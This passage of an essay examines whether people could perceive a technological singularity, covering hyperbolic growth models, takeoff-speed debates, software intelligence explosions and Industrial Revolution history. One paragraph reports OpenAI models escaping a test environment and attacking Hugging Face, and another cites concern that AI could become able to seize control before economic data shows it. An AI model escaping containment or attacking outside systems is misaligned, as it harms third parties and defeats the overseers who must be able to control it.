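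Hutter adds that producing too much information can amount to producing none. Readers would learn nothing from a library containing every possible book, because the directions for finding a particular book would have to be about as long as the book. The same would be true of the insiders' output only if they produced everything indiscriminately. Hutter expects them to compete for computing power, so they would have little reason to waste it that way.

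### What insiders would notice

Hutter concludes that the inhabitants of a virtual world would not notice if extra computing power sped up the whole world, themselves included. They would think faster, but everything they could compare their thoughts with would speed up equally, so progress would seem to continue at its normal pace. If they could see the outside world, it would appear to slow down, but its people would seem no less intelligent.

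The extra power could instead go into adding inhabitants. No individual would think any faster, though a larger society might produce more inventions each year. Hutter considers whether such a society could become a superorganism, like an ant colony, whose intelligence exploded even though no member's did. He is not confident that it would, because adding individuals to a decision does not clearly make it more intelligent.

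When only part of the world speeds up, the effect on an observer depends on which part. An insider who speeds up while the surroundings do not has more time to think between events, but gets less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter expects such an insider's decisions to be better reasoned but less well informed. Someone whose surroundings speed up while they do not receives more information before each decision, but has less time to consider it. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much information a mind with fixed resources can use or even search through.

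Ordinary people in an economy run largely by fast machines might have excellent data but too little time to think it through before the next decision was due. Hutter expects that any virtual world would in practice contain both fast and slow minds, so the slower minds inside it would have the same trouble following the faster ones as outsiders would.

### Unlimited time within four years

To show how speed might run away, Hutter quotes a series that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers. If the engineers are programs running on those computers, each doubling still takes two years of their own time. But after the first doubling they live twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The calendar intervals add up to

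2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

Subjective time, meaning time as the programs experience it, grows by two years with every doubling and has no limit.

| Doublings so far | Subjective years passed | Speed compared with a human | Calendar time left before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 year |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 months |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | about 34 hours |
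| 20 | 40 | about 1 million | about 2 minutes |

Outsiders would see one doubling in the first two years and all the others in the next two. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. To insiders, progress would never seem to take off. They would remember forty years in which computers had doubled in speed every two years, like an engineer looking back in 2010 on a career that began in 1970.

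Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and states its starting assumption, that processor speed would otherwise keep doubling every two years indefinitely. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson objected that history did not show the feedback that the series depends on. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He thought the truth would be more dramatic, because the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that were smarter as well as faster.

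The series also needs everything the engineers depend on to speed up with them. If a chip factory takes two calendar years to build, engineers thinking a thousand times faster than people will experience a two-thousand-year wait. The calendar intervals would then stop shrinking, and the insiders would notice that the outside world was holding them up.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

If observers advance along with events, they may never reach the point where understanding fails. Chislenko described the position of his "Concept Horizon" as always elusive. Michael Lorrey, another participant in the 1998 discussion, went further and said the singularity would always be in the future. He recognised that faster change would bring the horizon nearer, but expected people to compensate by growing more intelligent and seeing further along the curve. People who did not keep up would eventually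 be unable to understand those who did, which he called the generation gap in the extreme.

Lorrey did not show that the two effects would cancel out. A driver in thickening fog never reaches the edge of what they can see, but if visibility falls from 200 metres to 20, they have much less time to brake. Whether people can respond in time depends on how far ahead they can see and how long a response takes.

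The futurist Ray Kurzweil's position is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict. But in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that the change looks like a break only from people's present limited viewpoint. He expected humans to merge with their machines by about 2045 and understand far more as a result. On this reading, people who had merged with their machines would experience continuous growth, and only outsiders would see a break.

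In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in *The Gentle Singularity* about people who had not changed at all. He observed that users quickly went from amazement that AI could write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it would write a beautiful novel. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

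Exponential growth does look the same from every point on the curve. If something doubles every two years, then at any moment it is 32 times as large as it was ten years earlier and one thirty-second as large as it will be ten years later. This no longer holds if the doubling time shrinks. People can also get used to something without understanding it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people are used to AI mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it, picking up a few easy uses and not noticing how much else is available. Although he follows AI closely, he himself had not found the time to work out everything he could do with the latest models.

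Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* gives some historical support to Altman, since important technologies have often taken a long time to move from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. It also suggests he was trying to reassure readers. A Pew survey had found that 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts.

Altman said in July 2026 that people were "now, like, in the singularity", soon after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, disagreed because the models were still working on a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson did not dispute that the models had crossed a boundary, but his definition of a singularity was stricter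 than Altman's. If every new capability can count as part of a singularity, people may notice each step and still disagree about whether the singularity has started.

### People at the cutting edge

In 1998, Damien Sullivan accepted that progress would bewilder anyone who stood still while watching it. But he argued that the people causing the change, and those eagerly following their work, constantly revise their ideas. He saw no support for the view that even they would be unable to follow a singularity as it happened. He allowed, however, that beings who thought a thousand times faster might appear and swamp everyone else.

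Sullivan also pointed out that these people were already augmented. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and test the next, and he doubted that they could have designed the processors of the time without the earlier ones. He expected this kind of help to continue but saw no reason for it to turn exponential growth into an explosion.

His argument works best for people following their own field. Someone at the leading edge of chip design may still learn about protein engineering from the newspaper. If every field moves ten times faster, a specialist with no more time to read can follow only about a tenth as large a share of what is new. More specialists could divide the reading, but each would know less about how the parts affected one another.

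In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes his reaction to a graph that combines AI models' results on more than 40 tests. He says other people see a bunch of lines going up, but he feels "a sense of vertigo" because he knows a little about what lies behind them. His reaction is compatible with Sullivan's view, since people can follow a change and still find it dizzying. It also suggests that the public may be able to track the pace of progress on a graph without understanding why it matters to the people producing it.

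### Whether the same person would arrive

Vinge accepted part of the argument about horizons. He replied that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, and that augmented participants "might take it in stride". But he thought "horizon" implied that the traveller remained the same person, and he was not sure this would be true.

He compared the change with the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. The two differ so much that it seems wrong to describe the growth as an embryo crossing a horizon, even though one could call the child an enhanced embryo. He had the same doubt about minds running as distributed computer systems, where one self might have no clear boundary with another.

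Changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when the change is an improvement. Chislenko had already called this "death forward" and proposed that people live with it by giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of themselves as processes.

Whether a person can understand their own transformation depends most on what they remember from before it. An embryo has no beliefs, so a child has no embryonic view of the world to compare with its present one. An adult, though, can often remember what puzzled her at ten and explain it. Augmented people who kept their memories might likewise describe the whole change from a starting point that an ordinary human would recognise. If those memories were lost, their successors might understand the singularity perfectly well, but this would be little evidence that people could.

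### A century in a decade

The people in existing institutions have not been augmented, so they would experience a rapid change as outsiders. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, technologies and political ideas of 1925 to 2025 had arrived between 1925 and 1935. They think advanced AI would probably cause a comparable acceleration, but the exercise is useful even to someone who doubts this.

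In the compressed history, the first person walks on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

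MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. As in Hutter's uniform case, Kennedy would think ten times faster too. They therefore offer a second version, in which the century's technology arrives on its actual dates but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, which leaves them about a tenth of the usual time to think about each development.

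This version is more realistic, and it makes the first one's dates less plausible. The missile crisis lasted as long as it did partly because Soviet ships needed time to reach Cuba. Faster science would not have made those ships faster, and slow machinery can give people time to think. The danger is greatest where technology moves faster than the people in charge of it can respond, as with missiles that arrive in half an hour.

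MacAskill and Moorhouse expect science to speed up most in fields that researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect less acceleration in drug development and particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Observers might therefore have much less time to understand a new kind of software than to prepare for a new medicine, perhaps weeks rather than years.

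### What institutions can speed up

Institutions choose some of their delays. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may be a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times faster, as much would change in those 15 days as now changes in five months. A legislature could shorten the notice period quite easily, but people who wanted to object would then have less time to read the evidence.

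Other delays are harder to remove. A trial that has to follow patients for a year can't be finished sooner. People need to sleep, and negotiators who distrust each other may need many meetings before they believe each other. These steps limit how much an institution gains from speeding up the rest. Suppose an agency takes 100 days to reach a decision, spending 60 on analysis and 40 on consultation and argument. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the decision takes 46 days. Even if the analysis takes no time, 40 days remain, so the agency is only two and a half times faster in a world moving ten times faster. Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law.

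In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney worried that new ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. He imagined a "social shear", in which some people raced ahead, others hung back, and others tried to hold society together. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that society's limited ability to absorb change had long held back economic growth. If that were still true, society as a whole would change more slowly than the laboratories did, giving ordinary people more time to understand the changes that reached them. This would help much less with a dangerous invention that a small group could use without waiting for anyone else.

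MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI advisers might help institutions considerably, but that human brains and official schedules would still hold back good decisions. They add that institutions usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes. During the actual century, people who had grown up with radio, and later with computers, gradually took over from people who had not. A minister aged fifty at the start of the compressed decade would be only sixty at the end, and would have had to learn about all the same changes while in office.

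## What gradual and sudden growth would look like from within

The minister in the compressed decade would first have to notice that the compression had begun. Depending on the shape of the growth, anyone measuring it could have decades of warning or almost none. Several of the possible growth curves look nearly the same over any period of a few years.

### Steady and accelerating growth

An economy that grows 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. Exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve, so someone living through it could not identify a moment when takeoff began. Only something outside the curve can make one moment special, as when demand for water exceeds what a river can supply. An observer who knows the growth rate can predict such a moment long in advance.

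In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with size. The simplest case is

dy/dt = ky²

where *y* is output and *k* is a constant. Dividing by *y* gives a growth rate of *ky*, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Starting from *y*<sub>0</sub>, output after *t* years is

y = y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − k·y<sub>0</sub>·t)

Output becomes infinite when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero, at t = 1/(k·y<sub>0</sub>). If growth today is 2%, then k·y<sub>0</sub> is 0.02 and that happens in 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, as in Yudkowsky's series about the engineers who live on their own computers.

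| Years from now | Output, exponential | Output, hyperbolic | Yearly growth, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |

After ten years the two economies differ in size by about 2%, which one recession could hide. After forty years the difference is obvious, but only ten years remain. An observer who knew that growth was hyperbolic could calculate the remaining time from the growth rate, since growth of 10% a year means ten years left. In practice the observer would have to infer the shape of the curve from a few decades of imperfect data, then assume that growth would keep following it.

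Economists have trouble identifying the shape of growth even for the past. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by constant amounts rather than by the constant percentage that growth theory assumes. Productivity that starts at 100 reaches 120 after ten years if it gains 2 points a year, and 122 if it gains 2% a year. For the distant past, Philippon's model suggests long straight stretches with rare bends, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, after which the yearly gains were larger. Someone living at one of those bends would have needed years of data to tell it from a good decade.

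World output looks more hyperbolic over long periods. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long it took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took about 1,000 years and the next 600, followed by 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still. Anyone extending the list in 1975 would have expected output to double again within 15 years. From the doublings alone, they could not have been sure that the acceleration had stopped until about 1990, when output had still not doubled.

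### A new mode of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, divides the same history into modes of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. He fitted these modes to estimates of world output going back two million years, and found that output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. The economy therefore grew about 280 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode brought a speed-up in the same range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

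Two earlier transitions provide little evidence about the next one, and Hanson's estimate changed as he revised the work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) estimated a doubling time of between one month and four years for the next growth mode. By the December 2000 version, he expected a doubling time measured in days, though he said the evidence suggested this only weakly.

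How much warning people would get depends on what they were watching. Suppose a new kind of production starts at one millionth of the economy and doubles every three months. If the rest of the economy stays roughly the same size, the new part needs 20 doublings, or five years, to match it. After 40 months it is still only about 1%, so someone who followed only world output would see little change for more than three years and then a transformation within 20 months. They could have worked out when the new sector would match the rest of the economy if they had tracked its growth from the start.

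In his 1998 posts with colleagues, Finney made a similar point about thinking. For a long time, computers might add too little to the combined power of human brains and computers to affect progress, and then dominate the total within a few decades. Hanson replied that even after computers dominated, the economy would double perhaps every two years if they kept improving at their existing rate. He was not sure this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

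In *Economics of the Singularity*, a 2008 article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimated how much warning people would have of the next transition. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, after allowing for the faster pace, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of its first noticeable departure from ordinary fluctuations. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold, which is about 20 doublings, or one every five weeks on average. A transition like the start of farming would be more abrupt. In his model, the industrial transition was smoother because industry complemented farming, whereas farming substituted for hunting.

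Hanson's article opens with a confident statement that he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than either earlier revolution. He wrote on his blog that this was put "a bit too boldly" and that his last draft had said only that such a change might come and might be just as dramatic. Three years would be long enough to notice and measure a new growth mode, but it is much less clear that economists could agree on its causes in that time, given how long they have argued about the causes of the earlier ones.

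A sudden local jump, in which one project makes a large advance that no other project shares, gives the least public warning because global totals barely move. A laboratory that spent a hundred-thousandth of world output could become a thousand times better at designing software, and official statistics would not reflect this until it used or sold the results. The laboratory's staff might see the advance as it happened, so who gets a warning would depend mainly on who has access to the laboratory.

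### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to date a blow-up concerned people, not machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, noted that most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive, and growth might speed up with numbers. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

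N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / τ<sup>0.99</sup>

where *N* is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until it becomes infinite. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. The best fit put the end at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

The equation's estimates seemed to get more accurate over time. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the equation and the evidence he could have had, would have found the date to within 300 years. Elizabeth I would have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30, and by 1960 the margin was about ten. As a share of the time left, the margin shrank much less, from roughly a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about 15% for Napoleon and the 1960 estimate. The equation also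 implies a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his colleagues noticed this and explained that the assumption about communication would lose its meaning that far back, but they were less worried that it might also do so in the future.

On the day itself, IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) compared the projection of more than 25 billion people by 2020 with the United Nations' estimate of about 8.2 billion in 2024. Population growth had peaked in 1963, at about 2.3% a year, but the population did not fall below the equation's curve until around 1993. Growth in 1963 was well above the 1.6% that the equation implied, so the population could run ahead of the curve and then drift back to it. By 1993 the equation implied growth of 2.9% a year, about twice the actual rate. The population therefore stayed close to the curve for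 thirty years after the acceleration ended, but someone who compared growth rates could have spotted the trouble in the 1970s.

Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) asked two specialists what people could have known. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of von Foerster that "he got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and that nobody at the time knew growth was peaking. The demographer Dean Spears was harsher, saying experts already knew that the forecast's assumption rested on a misunderstanding, because the population was growing mainly through falling death rates among children. Death rates can fall only so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive.

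Cohen and Spears can both be right, because they mean different kinds of understanding. Demographers could explain the growth well enough to doubt that it would keep speeding up, but they could not notice the year it stopped accelerating. Von Foerster could track it very accurately with a wrong explanation. Mistakes of this kind can do harm. Popular Science describes China's one-child policy and India's forced sterilisations as responses to overpopulation panic, and Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without them.

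Von Foerster may have meant the date more as a provocation than a forecast. Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe people would multiply to infinity, and the paper ends with a call for some way to keep family size a little above two children. Yakovenko (2025), in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and still found hyperbolic growth, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030, but it began only around 1700. Population had at first grown exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years. The law that appeared to cover two thousand years had therefore held in that form for less than three hundred when von Foerster published it, and it was about to fail.

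### Growth with chance included

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar idea to world output, but allowed for luck. An epidemic might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years, so he treated the actual past as one of many that could have happened. In rough form his model is

growth rate = s·y<sup>B</sup> + δ + ε

The first term makes growth depend on the size of the economy. The second is a steady gain or loss, and the third is a random shock at every moment. He estimated *B* at 0.55, using data since 10,000 BCE. If the other terms are small, each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

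In Roodman's model, the median date for output to become infinite was 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that this would never happen was about 10<sup>−69</sup>. That tiny probability shows how strongly the equation tends towards explosive growth once its form is fixed. Roodman did not take it as a fact about the world, since infinite output would break the laws of physics.

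The date is also unstable. Other choices of data moved the median to 2041 or 2060. When Roodman ended his preferred series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moved it sixteen years later, so someone updating the forecast over that period would have come only about three years closer to the predicted explosion. Roodman also tested each observation against a model fitted only to earlier data. Output was unexpectedly high during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and unexpectedly low after 1960, so a forecaster using his model would have missed both changes.

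He still thinks discarding the model would be a mistake. Standard growth theory produces steady growth mostly because economists assume it. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth, the most natural source of a steady rate, fell fourfold. Nobody has a simple theory of why income growth stayed so steady. The steady growth could be a pause of a century or two in a much longer acceleration.

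Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable, in either direction, than the last two centuries suggest. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity depletes. Output accelerated towards infinity as before, but the resources then collapsed and output fell to zero. Until shortly before the collapse, people in that economy would have seen much the same figures as people heading for an explosion.

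### The dispute over takeoff

In arguments about AI, "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level machines to far more capable ones. In September 1998, Vinge gave odds on the form it would take, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought a very hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt one, was most likely. His list also allowed for a singularity that happened without being recognisable. He recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who believed the gentle version had happened centuries earlier.

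Yudkowsky made the fullest case for a jump in a 2008 debate with Hanson and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human researchers have improved their tools for centuries, but with much the same brains. An AI that improved its own design would use each gain to make further improvements. Yudkowsky argued that this loop should either die out or accelerate rapidly. Progress would continue at a speed people find comfortable only if the returns to further effort shrank at just the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that. He also drew on human evolution, noting that our brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on a similar plan, yet we can do far more. A modest improvement in an AI might bring a similar leap, perhaps in one laboratory before the wider economy had changed much.

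In the 1998 exchange, the philosopher Max More wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that superintelligence would come but doubted that it would throw away all the rules overnight, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Companies, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise first.

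Hanson agrees with More that the economy as a whole would change together, but he does not expect the change to be slow. A world economy that doubled every month would grow faster than in many accounts of a hard takeoff. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about where the change would happen. Hanson thinks progress comes from many small improvements, which firms copy and sell to one another, so no project can get far ahead of the rest. He had also argued in 1998 that a single gain in intelligence works like a single cut in costs, raising output once without permanently raising the growth rate. The problems that remain also get harder as engineers get smarter. If he is right, even very fast growth would leave traces in prices, wages and trade that outsiders could study.

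Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) turned part of this dispute into a test. He expected world output to double over a four-year period that ended before the first one-year doubling began. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. He expected this mainly because people would first build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI and find it profitable to use. He thought the chimpanzee comparison was misleading because evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology. Companies try very hard to make AI useful at every stage, so they should leave fewer large gains for one project to discover.

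Pure hyperbolic growth passes Christiano's test, but that isn't very reassuring. The four-year doubling begins when eight years remain and ends when four remain, and the one-year doubling begins when two remain. People in this debate would call this a slow takeoff, yet it leaves only two years between the two doublings. Hanson's timetable would be a borderline case. If output grew by 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% in four successive years, it would have slightly more than doubled before the yearly doublings began.

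The test also measures only output. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and AI takeoff speeds* (2020), objected that AI systems could become capable of seizing control before they had much effect on the economy. In that case the statistics would be accurate but give no warning. Christiano's argument suggests this is less likely to the extent that companies sell what they build, but it does little to rule out the possibility if a company has reasons to keep its best system to itself.

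Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect even less of a jump. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and people and organisations slowly learning to use those products. Each stage has its own delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis in hospitals, which seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in an independent study. Such failures make hospitals cautious, probably rightly. They expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. Electricity changed nearly everything, so a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have large effects.

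Slow diffusion would give most people far more time to understand what was happening to them, but it would delay the signs of change as well as the effects. If hospitals and banks take ten years to adopt a system, economic data will reflect little of what the newest systems can do, and an observer who relies on that data may be years behind. The delays affect AI companies least, because they can try a new model on their own research the day they finish training it.

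### A loop made of software

Recent models of an intelligence explosion therefore focus on that research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again. But the AI would make the easy improvements first, leaving harder ones for later. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

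In the simplest version of this model, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With an *r* of 1.2, the second takes 5.3 months and the fifth takes 3.8. With an *r* of 0.8, the second takes 7.1 months and the fifth takes a year. The first case leads to an explosion and the second to a slowdown, but after the second doubling they differ by less than two months, and software efficiency is hard to measure that precisely. Even the engineers might know for a year or more that something important was under way without knowing whether it would lead to an explosion or a slowdown.

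Eth and Davidson think the limited evidence from past algorithms favours a value above 1. In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on uncertain inputs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

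A shortage of computing power for experiments might stop the loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. One version of the calculation suggested that they can, quite easily. Another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, suggested that they hardly can at all. People trying to predict whether an explosion is possible therefore can't yet answer a fairly basic question about how AI research works.

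Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add links between fields. Even if software improvements were too weak to produce explosive growth alone, they might do so if better software also helped engineers design better chips, which could then run more software. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a much more gradual acceleration for the economy as a whole. In their model, the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest, much as the slowest step holds back a production line. Output in 2040 is only about 4% higher than it would have been otherwise, equivalent to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over fourteen years. People could live through the start of that acceleration without statisticians being able to show that it had begun.

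An explosion in software would also be easy to hide, at least for a while. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading company uses its newest systems internally while the public has older ones. When progress is slow, a six-month delay leaves outsiders with systems that are only slightly out of date. If efficiency doubled every month, the same delay would put them six doublings behind, and they would be judging the newest systems by ones 64 times less efficient.

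### When noticing is not enough

Smooth growth can outpace a response even when everyone sees it. In the earlier example of a new sector that doubles every three months, suppose a government has good statistics and starts drafting a law as soon as the sector reaches 1% of the economy. If the law takes two years to pass, it comes into force about four months after the sector has grown as large as the rest of the economy. To have the law in force a year before that point, the government would have to start when the sector was about 0.024% of the economy, and many other things of that size never become important.

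A sudden jump may be easy to notice but hard to explain. Until 1986, the highest temperature at which any material was known to conduct electricity without resistance was 23 degrees above absolute zero. By 1987, physicists had raised it to 93 degrees. Anyone in the field could see how big the change was, and other laboratories quickly repeated the result. Decades later, physicists still did not agree on how the new materials worked, so they could not say with confidence whether another jump of that size was possible.

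## What people understood of the Industrial Revolution and of nuclear fission

The Industrial Revolution was much harder to recognise than the jump in superconductors. It transformed how people in Britain worked and where they lived, yet for decades well-informed observers disagreed about whether anything unusual was happening. Their disagreements survive in books, speeches and letters from the time.

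### Growth that nobody could measure

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in March 1776, the same month that James Watt's improved steam engine first went into commercial use. Smith knew Watt, who had made instruments at the University of Glasgow while Smith taught there. But he explained growth mainly by the division of labour. In his example of a pin workshop, ten men who each did one or two steps together made about 48,000 pins a day, while a man working alone might not have made twenty. The book mentions steam engines mainly in a story about a boy who tied a string to a valve so that he could go and play.

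Smith had little to notice yet. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put the cotton industry, where factory machinery first spread widely, at about 1% of the British economy even in the early 1780s. Smith also thought a country could eventually acquire its "full complement of riches", the most that its soil, climate and position allowed. It could then advance no further, and its wages and profits would both be low.

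Thomas Malthus gave a harsher version of this limit in 1798. He argued that population, if unchecked, could double every 25 years, while food production could at best grow by the same fixed amount in each such period. At these rates, after 225 years there would be 512 times as many people but only ten times as much food, so hunger, disease or later marriage had to limit population. This described earlier centuries fairly well. But between 1801 and 1851 the population of Great Britain roughly doubled, and real wages (what wages would buy) were higher in 1851 than in 1801.

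People at the time disagreed about whether England's population was growing or shrinking. In 1780 the philosopher Richard Price argued, mainly from counts of houses, that England had lost nearly a quarter of its people since 1688. Two centuries later, E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed the figures from parish registers and found that the population had grown by more than a third. Price and his critics had no direct count of one of the largest changes of their lifetimes, because Britain did not hold its first census until 1801.

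### Ricardo changes his mind

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn created a lot of work for weavers, who still used handlooms in their own homes, and many former spinners joined them. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but did not try again to stop them, because the growing trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians John and Barbara Hammond, who thought this example had persuaded many economists that machinery would be equally painless everywhere.

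David Ricardo, a stockbroker who became the leading economist of his generation, shared the optimism. The first edition of his *Principles*, in 1817, did not mention that machines might harm workers. That year John Barton, who had written a pamphlet on the labouring classes, told him that machines could reduce the demand for labour, but Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce that demand. Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition in which he said his opinions on the subject had undergone "a considerable change".

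The new chapter rests on an invented example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for a year's labour. His workers normally produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 to spend. One year he has half of them build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 of goods. Once he has spent his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to pay workers the following year. He is as rich as before and makes the same profit, but he can employ fewer than half as many people.

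Ricardo explained that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clearer. He thought real inventions came gradually and mostly affected how people invested new savings, so the speed of change mattered to his conclusion. He still opposed discouraging the use of machinery. In a letter of June 1821 he considered the extreme case, writing that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

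Nobody knows exactly why Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think events are a likelier cause than Barton's argument, which Ricardo had already considered and dismissed. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief. That August, troops broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 in Manchester, where the weavers' anger had fed demands for political reform. A summary by MIT Stone Center (2026) states without qualification that Ricardo changed his mind after personally witnessing the collapse of weavers' living standards. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues doubt that the change was so large, because on their reading Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise saving and eventually the demand for labour.

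The figures that Acemoglu and Johnson collect for handloom weavers look like this:

| Date | Handloom weavers | Power looms in factories | Handloom weaver's weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | almost none | 20 shillings |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8 shillings 3 pence |
| early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | at least 100,000 | 6 shillings 3 pence |

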